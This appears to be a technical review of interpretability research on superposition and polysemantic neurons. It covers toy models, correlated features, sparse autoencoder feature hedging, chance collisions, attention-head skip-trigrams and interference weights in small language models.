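The team trained the compression network with and without its ReLU, using 2 to 12 dimensions. Without the ReLU, it performed PCA, as theory predicts, and its feature directions reproduced the circle. With the ReLU and fewer than six dimensions, it did the same. From six to ten dimensions, it arranged the features in opposed pairs, and the ReLU removed negative interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own dimension, and the circle disappeared from the weights.

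The change at six dimensions makes sense because 12 features form six opposed pairs, and a network with fewer dimensions cannot give each pair its own dimension. Data arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere gave a similar result, with the two kinds of network alike in two or three dimensions and different in larger layers.

The features in this experiment are not very sparse. With the default settings that Prieto and colleagues list, an average of about 4.3 of the 12 are active per input. Elhage and colleagues had already found that dense, correlated features favor PCA-like solutions, so the result does not show that equally correlated but much rarer features would also form a circle.

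### Words that help to reconstruct each other

Prieto and colleagues then trained the compression network on their lists of words from Wikipedia. Each list shows which of the 10,000 most frequent words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs of the WikiText-103 collection, not counting words such as "the" and "of". They used about 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for validation.

Before the ReLU, the network's output for word $i$ is

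$$|w_i|^2x_i + \sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j + b_i.$$

The sum in the middle is interference from other words. It is noise when the features are independent, but it can be evidence when they are related, since the presence of "December" makes "Christmas" more likely. Prieto and colleagues call interference constructive when it moves the output toward the correct value.

In the extreme case, all the interference is useful. Suppose the features are so strongly related that all inputs lie in a space of only $D$ dimensions, and $W^TW$ projects onto that space. The projection leaves every input unchanged, so without a ReLU or constant the reconstruction is exact. The interference must therefore supply exactly what the word's own contribution lacks:

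$$\sum_{j \neq i}(w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_j = (1 - |w_i|^2)\,x_i.$$

Two words that always occur together are the simplest example. One dimension can represent both, with a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$ on each. When both are present, each output gets 0.5 from its own word and 0.5 from the other, which adds up to the correct value of 1.

Real text is only approximately like this, but the trained network did use the relations between words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was 0.2 instead of 1. In 81% of the validation examples that contained "Christmas", the other words brought this output closer to 1. "December" and "Day" were among the words that helped. The other words also helped in 81% of the examples that contained "Beatles", which the network could hardly reconstruct when it appeared alone. In context, the network accounted for more than half of the variance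 of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames.

A feature can depend on constructive interference in some examples and still need harmful interference filtered out in others. For example, words related to the Beatles also appear in passages that never name the band, where they push the output for "Beatles" upward. A negative constant and the ReLU keep that output at or near zero.

The geometry of the learned directions matches how words occur together. January appears more often with December and February than with August, and PCA of the month data gives a circle. The network's learned directions for the months also form a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they accompany. A linear decoder with no ReLU recovered 98% of the variance in the months, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

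For most words, however, a linear decoder was not enough. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if a decoder reached a score of 0.5. A linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words from superposition, and another 4,073 required a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 words were in neither group.

### How layer size and weight decay affect the arrangement

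With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports terms or proper names. Medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate clusters within a larger science cluster. The clusters weakened as the layer grew to 800 dimensions, where the network had more room to keep related words apart.

Different groups of words lost their structure at different sizes. The directions for the months became nearly perpendicular in layers where the rarer Roman numerals still had an ordered arrangement. This fits the general pattern that frequent features get their own dimensions first.

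The clusters came back when Prieto and colleagues trained the larger network with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. They explain this by comparing the total squared weight of two solutions. If the network relies on the ReLU to filter interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length about 1, because its own signal must supply nearly all of the output. The total is then about the number of represented features. If $W^TW$ is a projection onto $D$ dimensions, the total is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is $D$. With 10,000 represented words and 200 dimensions, the first total is about 10,000 and the second is 200.

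A network that gives 200 words a dimension each and drops the rest has the same total as the projection, 200, so a small total does not by itself favor sharing. The projection is better only because the words are related, which lets 200 well-chosen combinations predict more of the list than any 200 single words. Weight decay heavily penalizes filtering, and the correlations in the text determine which of the two less penalized alternatives has the lower error.

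The effect was stronger when each example covered more text. More words were active at once, but fewer principal components accounted for 95% of the variance, and a linear decoder reproduced more of the network's output.

Prieto and colleagues found the same kinds of clusters and circles in a second collection of web text. They also found them in a two-layer transformer trained to report which words had occurred so far in a passage. Transformers are the type of network behind modern language models, but this task is still close to reconstructing a list of words, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained to predict the next word.

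A circle in a network's activity can reflect quantities the network calculates with, rather than correlated features. In another experiment, the team trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, where sums start again from 0 after 112. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers tended to occur together, but the learned representations still formed circles. The network was using sines and cosines to do the addition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when the team kept only the part of the representation that encoded these sines and cosines, and to 3% when they removed only that part. Researchers therefore have to check how inputs occur together before attributing a shape to correlation.

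### Inputs that break the usual pattern

An overlap that helps on typical inputs can cause errors on unusual ones. The two words that always occur together during training share one dimension, so if only one of them appears in a new text, the network outputs 0.5 for both. It should output 1 for the word that is present and 0 for the other.

"Christmas" is an example of the first kind of mistake in the Wikipedia network. The network outputs 0.2 for the word in isolation, which suggests that it would largely miss "Christmas" in a text with nothing else about the holiday. The weather-report abbreviation "mbar", for millibar, is a stronger example. Related terms such as "barometric" improved the reconstruction of "mbar" in every validation example that contained it, but the network could not reconstruct it in an unusual context.

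The second kind of mistake is less common because the negative constant suppresses weak evidence. Prieto and colleagues also found that the months' effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel when a passage lists all twelve, so the list does not produce a false "Christmas". But stronger suppression also lowers the output when the word is present, which makes it harder to detect in unfamiliar contexts.

In the earlier table of two features, a network that stores the average of two features that always occur together has a loss of 0.0083. If the features become independent, its loss rises to 0.0308, about nine times the loss of a network that stores them in opposite directions.

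Clustering with related words is also poor evidence that the network represents a word well. Prieto and colleagues found that words for which the network explained less than 30% of the variance still formed meaningful clusters. The network had learned what kind of passage each of these words belongs to, but often not whether the word was present.

### Dictionaries that merge correlated features

The same incentive affects sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to estimate a network's features. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, each with a unit, called a latent, whose value sets how strongly to use that direction. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature. But if the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, it has to leave something out, and merging correlated features can reduce the autoencoder's error. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso named this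 effect in *Feature Hedging* (2025) and tested it with a dictionary of one latent.

The team used artificial activity with 50 dimensions and two features in perpendicular directions. Each feature had the value 1 when active. The first was active on 25% of inputs, and they varied how the second depended on it.

| Relation | Second active when first is active | Second active when first is not | What the latent learned |
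|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The first feature only |
| Second requires first | 20% | 0% | The first plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | A mixture under a weak sparsity penalty, the first only under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The first minus some of the second |

The sparsity penalty discourages latents from being active. It helps keep positively correlated features separate because a latent that mixes them is also active when the second feature occurs alone. If the second feature never occurs without the first, the penalty doesn't prevent the mixture. It also doesn't help with negatively correlated features, because mixing them makes the latent less active. With two latents, the dictionary separated the two features in both correlated cases.

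A calculation shows why mixing lowers the error. In another test by Chanin and colleagues, the first feature occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the second on 10%. The dictionary uses the same direction to read the activity and to reconstruct it. If that direction is the first feature, the average squared error is 0.10, all of it from missing the second. The best direction adds 0.30 units of the second feature for each unit of the first, which reduces the error to about 0.07. This direction is the principal component of the activity measured from zero, much like the merged pairs in the networks of Elhage and colleagues.

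The mixture comes from the dictionary, because the two feature directions in the artificial activity are perpendicular and there is no superposition. A latent that responds to several related things is therefore not enough to show that a network's own feature directions overlap.

Chanin and colleagues then looked for the effect in the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens (words or pieces of words), added 64 latents and trained for another 250 million. For comparison, they also continued training the original dictionaries on the same text without adding latents. If an old latent had absorbed part of a feature, adding a new latent for that feature should remove that part from the old one. Their hedging degree measures how much the old latents changed along the new latents' directions, minus the change along 64 random directions.

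Across dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 latents, the hedging degree fell as the dictionaries grew but never reached zero. It was much higher in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, the team added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192. The new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use for these and other kinds of link.

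But random directions are a weak baseline. A language model's activity varies much more in some directions than in others, and both old and new latents probably align with those directions. Changes in the old latents could therefore line up with the new ones better than with random directions, even without any merging. The strong dependence on dictionary size and the example of "rel" are both consistent with hedging, but the hedging degree cannot show how much of any particular latent is a mixture, because the model's true features are unknown.

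Shi and colleagues note that merging correlated features can look like a success or a failure, depending on the aim. Merging is an efficient way to lower the error of a network that has to reconstruct typical text, but it is a defect for a researcher who wants one direction per property.

### What counts as hallucinated when features are related

With related features, only the difference between the output's correlations and those in the data is hallucinated.

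In the compression network, the two features that are always active together have a covariance of 0.0225 in the data at $p = 0.1$. If the network stores only their average, its output for the first feature has a covariance of 0.0267 with the second feature. Most of this covariance is therefore true, and the excess of 0.0042 is hallucinated. If the features were independent, the same weights would give a covariance of 0.0154, all of it hallucinated.

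But matching covariances are not enough to show that a network has learned the right relation. When both features are always active together, the earlier quadratic neuron that receives only $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$ matches the target on every input, so all its covariances are correct, including the one with $x_2^2$. But its input does not include $x_2$, so if the second feature occurred alone, the target would be $x_2^2$ and the output would be 0.

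We can ask whether a shared neuron's output has the right relations to the features on its training inputs, and whether the neuron responds correctly when one feature changes and the others do not. With independent features in the quadratic model, the two answers agree because the covariances determine the coefficients. With related features, they can differ. If the features always occur together in the data, we can't answer the second question without new inputs that separate them, such as a text that mentions December but not Christmas.

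## Polysemantic neurons without a shortage of neurons

The tradeoff between true and hallucinated correlations predicts polysemantic neurons when features outnumber neurons. In several toy models, however, polysemantic neurons also appear when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so their presence does not show that a network has too few neurons.

### Features that collide by chance

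Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, describe one way neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons for every feature, which they call incidental polysemanticity. Training starts from random weights, so one neuron may happen to be the best initial match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and airplanes. Training can then strengthen both connections instead of moving one feature to an unused neuron.

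The team's preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a variant of the compression network of Elhage and colleagues. It has $N$ features, at least as many hidden units ($D \ge N$), no constants, and a ReLU only at the output. Each training input has exactly one active feature, with the value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute activities in the hidden layer. When only feature $i$ is active, those activities are the entries of $w_i$, so the loss is

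$$L = \sum_i \Big[(1-|w_i|^2)^2 + \sum_{j \neq i}\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2 + \lambda\sum_a |W_{ai}|\Big].$$

The team told a reader that the penalty was necessary because without it the feature directions could rotate freely, and asking what a single unit responds to would mean little. For a direction of a given length, the penalty is lowest when it lies along one unit's axis.

The penalty also produces a race between units. If we ignore overlaps, gradient descent changes the size of each nonzero weight at the rate

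$$\frac{d|W_{ai}|}{dt} = 4\,(1-|w_i|^2)\,|W_{ai}| - \lambda.$$

The upward push on a weight is proportional to its size, but the downward push is the same for all weights, so large weights grow and small ones shrink. With $\lambda = 0.04$ and a squared length of 0.95, the threshold between growing and shrinking is 0.2. A weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02, and a weight of 0.1 shrinks at the same rate. The threshold rises as training continues, until each feature has one large weight left, usually on the unit where its weight was largest at the start.

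Any two features have their largest initial weights on the same unit with probability $1/D$. There are $N(N-1)/2$ pairs of features, so the expected number of these collisions is $N(N-1)/2D$. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them does not stay on the unit. If the signs are opposite, the interference is negative and the output ReLU removes it, so both features stay. Half of all collisions have opposite signs, so about $N^2/4D$ units become polysemantic.

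The team trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The number of polysemantic units fell in proportion to $1/D$, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The formula gives 64 polysemantic units in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest. It would take 16,384 hidden units, or 64 hidden units per feature, to bring the number down to 1.

These shared units do not lower the loss. Two opposite directions of length 1 have exactly the same loss as two perpendicular ones, because the features are never active together. In the earlier compression example, storing two features as $x_1 - x_2$ helped because they had to share one dimension. Here the same arrangement arises by accident, and training does not undo it because doing so would not lower the loss.

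The absence of inputs with two active features is also the experiment's main weakness. In the discussion of *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that the effect would shrink greatly, perhaps to nothing, if features were sometimes active together. The team had not tested this. They agreed that the result depends on features never being active together, but considered that assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

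A calculation suggests that whether training separates two features sharing a unit depends on how rare they are. Suppose the two features share the unit with opposite signs, another unit is free, and each feature is independently active with probability $p$. Turning one direction by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, toward the free unit raises the average penalty by about $\lambda p\theta$ and lowers the average squared error by about $2p^2\theta^2$. For small enough angles, the increase in the penalty is larger, so the loss rises before it falls. With $\lambda = 0.04$, it rises over the first 5° of the 90° turn at $p = 0.1$, but over the first 43° at $p = 0.001$. Ordinary fluctuations in training might therefore separate two common features, but are much less likely to separate two rare ones.

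Lecomte and colleagues identify noise in the neurons' activity, as well as an L1 penalty, as a possible source of incidental polysemanticity. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) credits another proposal involving noise to Marshall and Kirchner's *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory* (2024). In this proposal, a network trained with dropout, which switches off neurons at random, can protect a feature by storing it redundantly over several neurons. Each neuron then carries parts of several features.

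The word "incidental" has a second use in this literature. Ivanov and colleagues apply "incidental interference" to features such as marine biology and abstract algebra, which a network can pack into the same dimensions because they almost never occur together. This sharing saves space, unlike a chance collision in a wide layer.

### Three routes without superposition

Lawrence Chan argues more broadly for distinguishing polysemanticity from superposition, the phenomenon used to explain it. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) gives three ways in which neurons could respond to several things even if the layer represents no more features than it has dimensions.

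Neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them for every feature. One possible reason is that the feature directions are perpendicular but don't line up with the neurons. The nonlinear function on each neuron usually favors alignment, but Chan points out that sparsity weakens this pressure. A misaligned network may make errors only when two features are active together. If that is rare, regularization or noise in the gradient can outweigh the gradient signal that would correct those errors. Chan trained small networks to compute absolute values or the logical AND of pairs of inputs, with enough neurons for an aligned solution without error. In many settings, the networks got stuck at a low but nonzero loss. Much wider networks reached zero loss, but their neurons were still polysemantic.

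Misalignment can also be part of the computation. To multiply two independent numbers, a network can use the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

Two quadratic neurons can compute the product of $x$ and $y$ if the network can subtract one neuron's output from the other's. The squared terms cancel and leave the product, which is a true correlation in this task. Both neurons respond to $x$ and to $y$, but the problem has only two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. A researcher who varied one input at a time would see two polysemantic neurons and might wrongly conclude that the network was short of neurons.

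Chan's second route to polysemantic neurons is through features that do not correspond to directions. He cites a finding that scaling the activity of one layer of InceptionV1 changed what later layers represented, even though scaling does not change the activity's direction. If meaning depends on strength as well as direction, one neuron can take part in several meanings without directions overlapping. Chan still expects linear features to explain the vast majority of what networks do, because linear methods for reading and steering networks work well.

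The third route to polysemantic neurons is memorization with binary codes. Ten neurons that are each on or off can give about a thousand items a separate pattern. Each neuron is then on for roughly half of the items, and those items need not have anything in common. Theorists use such codes to prove how much a network of a given size could store. The proofs often require extremely large or small weights, so Chan doubts that training produces these exact constructions. He thinks something similar could happen when a network has to memorize large amounts of patternless data.

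These are only possibilities. Chan had no example of a real model with polysemantic neurons but no superposition, and he thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe. Misaligned directions, in particular, do not easily explain why some language-model neurons respond to apparently unrelated things.

A reply to his essay adds that some neurons may only look polysemantic. The commenter imagines a researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks entropy. Its value rises when a system gets warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it has two meanings. A researcher can also count several meanings when the network is responding to a single word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that excite a neuron may share a word form, such as "bank", which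 is used for both rivers and money. In both cases the number of meanings depends on the researcher's list of features, so the neuron isn't evidence that features have to compete for space.

### The same loss with different neurons

Chance collisions and misaligned directions both suggest that several arrangements may fit the data equally well. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found such arrangements in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* by changing only how they trained a network.

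The data had 512 features, each active on one input in 64, so about eight were active at a time. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers. The network passed these through a layer of ReLU neurons and had to recover all 512 features. In the main experiments the layer had 1,024 neurons, two for every feature, so neurons were not scarce, though the features still overlapped in the 64 input numbers.

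The team presented the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each training step, ended with almost the same loss but very different neurons. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and another 5 had two. At low learning rates, a large share of the neurons were polysemantic, and most of these responded to most of the features. The team could not work out what those neurons computed.

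The monosemantic neurons had negative constants, which filter out weak interference as they do in the compression network, so the researchers started all the constants near −1. No neuron was active at first, so the gradient was zero. They used weight decay to bring the constants slowly back toward zero until neurons began to respond. They switched the decay off for the second half of training, so the final networks minimized the original loss. These networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and their loss was equal or slightly lower.

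Even these networks kept a small group of polysemantic neurons. There were 65 such neurons with 64 input numbers, 33 with 32, and 130 with 128. Together they computed a nearly linear function that raised each output slightly in proportion to the apparent strength of its feature. A linear function of 64 numbers needs only about 64 neurons, however many features there are. The neurons were polysemantic because this function involved all the features at once.

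An L1 penalty on the neurons' activity also made the networks more monosemantic, although the same kind of penalty makes chance collisions permanent in the model of *Incidental polysemanticity*. The results probably differ because the ReLU is in a different place. In the collision model, a hidden unit can be positive for one feature and negative for another, and the output ReLU separates them. Jermyn and colleagues applied the ReLU to the neurons, so a neuron cannot use a negative value to represent a second feature.

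The losses were not always equal. Networks that started with negative constants had slightly higher losses than the more polysemantic ones when they had 256 to 512 neurons, and lower losses when they had more than 512. This fits the team's weakly held view that polysemantic neurons help when there are too few neurons. In another task, the network had to output the absolute values of signed features. The more monosemantic networks had clearly lower losses on this task, so the training that led to polysemantic neurons had stopped at a worse solution.

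### What the lowest loss leaves open

Knowing which arrangement of neurons has the lowest loss lets us predict what a network will learn only if one kind of arrangement has that loss and training finds it. In the collision model, many arrangements tie for the lowest loss, and which one the network learns depends on its random initialization. In the absolute-value task, the best arrangement was more monosemantic, but some training runs didn't find it. Shi and colleagues similarly note that phase diagrams show the solutions training reached rather than comparing the best possible ones.

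The argument is strongest when features outnumber neurons, because feature directions then overlap in every arrangement that has the lowest loss in the quadratic model at high kurtosis. When there is a neuron for every feature, the lowest loss in that model is zero, and at that minimum the neurons can be polysemantic only if the perpendicular feature directions are rotated away from the neuron axes.

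So the tradeoff can explain why some sharing is worthwhile without explaining all the sharing in a trained network. If two networks have the same size and the same loss, but one has far more polysemantic neurons, the need to fit more true correlations cannot explain the difference.

### Observations that separate the causes

The table compares the results expected from each cause when the features are known and independent. The predictions for a shortage of neurons come from the quadratic model with kurtosis above 3.

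| Observation | Too few neurons | Chance collisions | Rotated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| More neurons | Overlap is no longer needed once every feature can have a neuron | Number of shared neurons halves when the layer doubles | No necessary change |
| Features active more often | Less sharing | Probably less sharing | Probably better alignment |
| New random start | Similar capacities, though partners can change | Similar number of shared neurons, but different pairs | Different mixtures |
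| Feature directions | Overlap | Overlap | Perpendicular |

Adding neurons is the most informative of the first three tests if the experimenter also varies the training. Jermyn and colleagues found more monosemantic neurons in wider layers, but networks with twice as many neurons as features could still be mostly polysemantic after training at a low learning rate. If neurons remain polysemantic in a wider layer, that is evidence against a shortage of neurons as the cause, but it does not identify which other cause is responsible.

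The effect of sparsity is harder to interpret. More frequent features make sharing less beneficial in the quadratic model, but they made neurons more polysemantic in the recovery task of Jermyn and colleagues. The change began when about 16 features were active per input, a quarter of the input dimensions, and almost no monosemantic neurons remained at about 128. With that many active features, the networks could no longer recover the features exactly from 64 numbers, and they gradually switched to a different method. Very rare features also reduced the number of monosemantic neurons, but mainly because the networks learned them slowly while the constants were already decaying toward zero. Slower decay restored some of the lost monosemantic neurons.

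Retraining from another random start best distinguishes the tradeoff from chance collisions when features differ in importance. If the tradeoff is the cause, the same features, those of intermediate importance, should share dimensions every time. In the collision model, where all features are equally important, a particular pair shares a unit with probability of about $1/(2D)$ in a layer of $D$ units, or 1 in 512 for 256 units, so a pair that shares a unit in one run should almost never do so again in the next.

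If the measured feature directions overlap, a rotation alone can't explain the polysemantic neurons. The overlap still doesn't show whether the cause is a shortage of neurons or chance, since two features that collide with opposite signs overlap completely. Shi and colleagues therefore treat the number of features a decoder can recover as a separate question. If that number exceeds the number of dimensions, the layer holds more features than perpendicular directions would allow.

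*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests copying a neuron that carries two features, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the output stays the same, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing training. If each copy ends up with one feature, the sharing was avoidable at the new width. But copying adds a neuron to the layer, so the features could also separate if the original layer had no neurons to spare. Overwriting an unused neuron with the copy would keep the width fixed and better test whether the features shared a neuron by chance.

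## Evidence from trained language models

Nobody can calculate the two parts of the quadratic model's loss for a trained language model, because its features are unknown. Estimates of the features can also be worse than evaluations suggest. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. The evidence from language models is therefore indirect. Researchers have found errors and overlaps that the tradeoff would lead us to expect, but they haven't measured the error that sharing prevents.

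Language models are also trained with a different loss, cross-entropy, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. This loss doesn't split into squared covariances, and it can favor polysemantic neurons for a different reason.

Bricken and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by its own token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise splits its probability equally among the other three, for an average loss of $\tfrac34 \ln 3$, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron has the lower loss even though there is no superposition.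 The team also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and individual neurons still mixed features.

### False pairings in attention heads

The clearest examples of the errors the tradeoff predicts come from models so small that researchers can read their behavior from the weights, token by token, without estimating any features. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues studied transformers with a single layer of attention heads and no neurons. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, changing the probabilities of the possible next tokens.

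A head can represent patterns of three tokens called skip-trigrams. In "keep … in mind", the earlier token is "keep", the current token is "in" and the next token is "mind". But the head has no separate weight for each triple. One set of weights determines how strongly the current token $b$ attends to an earlier token $a$, and another determines how $a$ changes the score of each possible next token $c$. The combined effect is roughly a product:

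$$f(a,b,c) = f_1(a,b)\,f_2(a,c).$$

Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" must both attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" must raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay". The head therefore also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

We can write the effects as a matrix with rows for "in" and "at" and columns for "mind" and "bay". The desired effects and the effects of one head are then

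$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The same two matrices describe two features of importance 1 and a single quadratic neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2$. In both cases the desired matrix has rank 2, but one attention head or neuron can only produce a matrix of rank 1, so fitting both true relations also produces false ones. Adding a second head or neuron would solve the problem.

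If errors in all four entries counted equally, the head could do no better than a squared error of 1, either by fitting one phrase and dropping the other or by giving all four pairings half strength. The quadratic model has the same tie at $k = 3$. Sharing the head is better only if a false pairing adds less to the loss than a missing phrase does. *A Mathematical Framework* calls this sharing "likely a good trade for the model on balance", but leaves open how much the errors add to the loss.

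The language model differs from the quadratic model in several other ways. Its scarce resource is attention heads, which are far outnumbered by the possible combinations of tokens. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, which is the number of entries in each of a head's expanded matrices, and 125 trillion triples. The attention that a token receives also depends on the rest of the text, because a head's attention weights add up to 1. Finally, a false pairing in one head need not appear in the model's predictions, because other parts of the model can offset it. For example, the direct connection from the current token to the next could make "mind" less likely after "at" in every context.

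Elhage, Nanda and colleagues say that their published examples are slightly cherry-picked, but that such errors are very common in the expanded weights. Because the errors follow from the form of the head, they are good evidence that limited components produce false associations as a by-product of true ones. To test whether the true association lowers the loss more than the false one raises it, one could remove the head's effect on "bay" after "in" and measure how much the loss falls, then remove "keep … at bay" altogether and measure how much the loss rises.

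### A dense layer trained to imitate a sparse one

Researchers who lack a list of features can also build a language model whose neurons are easy to interpret and treat those neurons as the features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each layer had 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active could pass on their output for each token.

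The team checked how interpretable the neurons were by having a language model describe what activates a neuron and then use the description to pick out new examples that activate it. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, narrow | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
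| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer predicted text as well as the sparse model did with eight times as many. Its neurons were much harder to describe, as we would expect if they shared features. But making the dense model as wide as the sparse one made its neurons only slightly easier to describe, and the margins of error overlap. This is weak evidence against the idea that neurons share features because there are too few of them, since a wider layer can also represent more features, and its neurons may still have to share.

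The team then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to give the same output as the sparse model's middle layer for the same input. The training used squared error, as in the quadratic model. The dense layer reached a normalized squared error of 0.078, where 0 would be a perfect copy.

Korznikov and colleagues measured which dense neurons carried a given sparse neuron by averaging each dense neuron's activity over the inputs that activated the sparse neuron. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's total, and they use this second number as their measure of polysemanticity. It adds little to the first number. There are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, so if each sparse neuron is tied to 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron is tied to an average of 160 sparse ones. The first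 number is more informative because it could have been several hundred if each feature had been spread over the whole layer.

The four sparse neurons with the most influence on one dense neuron responded to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", and each promoted a different kind of next word. These features have little in common, but because they respond to different tokens, they are never active at the same position. In the quadratic model, a cross-term between two such features would always be zero and add no error. The example therefore fits the tradeoff, though it is only one neuron.

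The team tested more systematically whether sparse neurons that are active together share dense neurons. For each pair of sparse neurons, they measured the distance between the two neurons' distributions over the dense neurons, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. The distance averaged 0.29 for pairs that were active together at least 32 times as often as chance would predict, and 0.44 for pairs that tended to be active together less often than chance would predict. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the same dense neurons absorb features that occur together.

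But the measure is biased toward this result. Suppose two sparse neurons are always active together, and each corresponds to a separate group of dense neurons. The two averages then cover the same inputs, so the distributions are identical and the distance is 0, even though the features share no neurons. Some of the difference between 0.29 and 0.44 must come from this effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

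The neurons' weights also give evidence of mixing. For each dense neuron, the team averaged the weights of the sparse neurons tied to it, counting those with stronger ties more heavily. The dense neuron's own weights had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with this average, compared with 0.15 when the team shuffled the ties. The average therefore accounts for about 36% of the squared length of the dense neuron's weights, which leaves much of what the neuron computes unexplained.

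Korznikov and colleagues do not test whether a feature's rarity or importance predicts how it shares neurons, the relationship the allocation formula describes, but their model would allow such a test. The sparse neurons they illustrate vary widely in rarity. One that responds to "made sure" is active on 0.01% of tokens, while one that responds to the punctuation just before a surprise in the story is active on 0.45%. One could estimate a neuron's importance from its contribution to the layer's output. If the tradeoff determines how features share neurons, then among equally rare features, the more important ones should overlap less with others.

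We don't have the error of a dense layer that drops features instead of sharing neurons among them, so we can't tell how much of the dense layer's accuracy comes from sharing. The average sparse neuron is active on about one token in a thousand. For 1,024 quadratic neurons and 8,192 equally important two-valued features that are active this rarely, the earlier formulas give an unexplained variance of 87.5% with dropping and just over 1% with sharing. The error of 0.078 is much closer to the second figure. But real features are unequally important, so a layer that kept only the 1,024 most useful sparse neurons might leave far less than 87.5% of the variance unexplained.

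The imitation task also differs from ordinary training because the dense layer learned to copy an existing sparse layer, while an ordinary language model learns its features and their arrangement together.

### Connections that exist because features share dimensions

Overlap affects the connections between layers as well as the activity within them. If two layers both represent features in superposition, a weight that connects two related features also connects other features that share their dimensions. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study these unwanted connections, which they call interference weights, in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*. Their team at Anthropic describes the results as very preliminary.

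There are two ways to define interference weights. The first counts as interference the difference between each observed weight and its ideal weight, which is the weight the network would have if its features were not in superposition. The second sets a single connection to zero and measures the change in the loss. If the loss gets noticeably worse, the connection is real; otherwise it is interference.

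The earlier example with three features and two quadratic neurons shows how these definitions relate to hallucinated correlations. Its output contains $0.9x_1^2$, where the target has $x_1^2$, and $-0.9x_1x_2$, which the target doesn't have. If we could delete only the cross-term, the loss would fall by 0.81, so it is interference by both definitions. Deleting the square would raise the loss by 8.91, so the square is real by the second definition, although the 0.1 missing from its coefficient also counts as interference by the first.

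Olah and colleagues looked for a toy model that reproduces patterns found in a real one. Bricken and colleagues had trained two one-layer language models that differed only in their random seeds, and used sparse autoencoders to estimate the features of each. Both models had a feature for Arabic script, and the two versions' activity had a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues then calculated each version's weight for every possible next token, which is how much the feature changes that token's score. A small group of tokens, mostly parts of Arabic characters, had large positive weights in both models. The vast majority of tokens had weights near zero, and these weights were largely uncorrelated between the two models. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the weights near zero were interference.

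The toy model is the compression network that represents 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs, in 20 dimensions. Its weights also form a large group around zero and a smaller positive group. When the researchers trained a second network from a different seed, the positive weights were positive again, but the weights around zero were unrelated to those in the first network. In the toy model, they could measure the loss to confirm that the group around zero was interference.

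This shows that superposition can produce the pattern, but other causes could too. Weights that training has hardly changed from their random starting values would also differ between seeds and cluster around zero. Olah and colleagues had to stop training early to get a close match, which makes this alternative harder to dismiss. In fully trained toy networks, the interference still differed between seeds, but it became more regular than in the language model.

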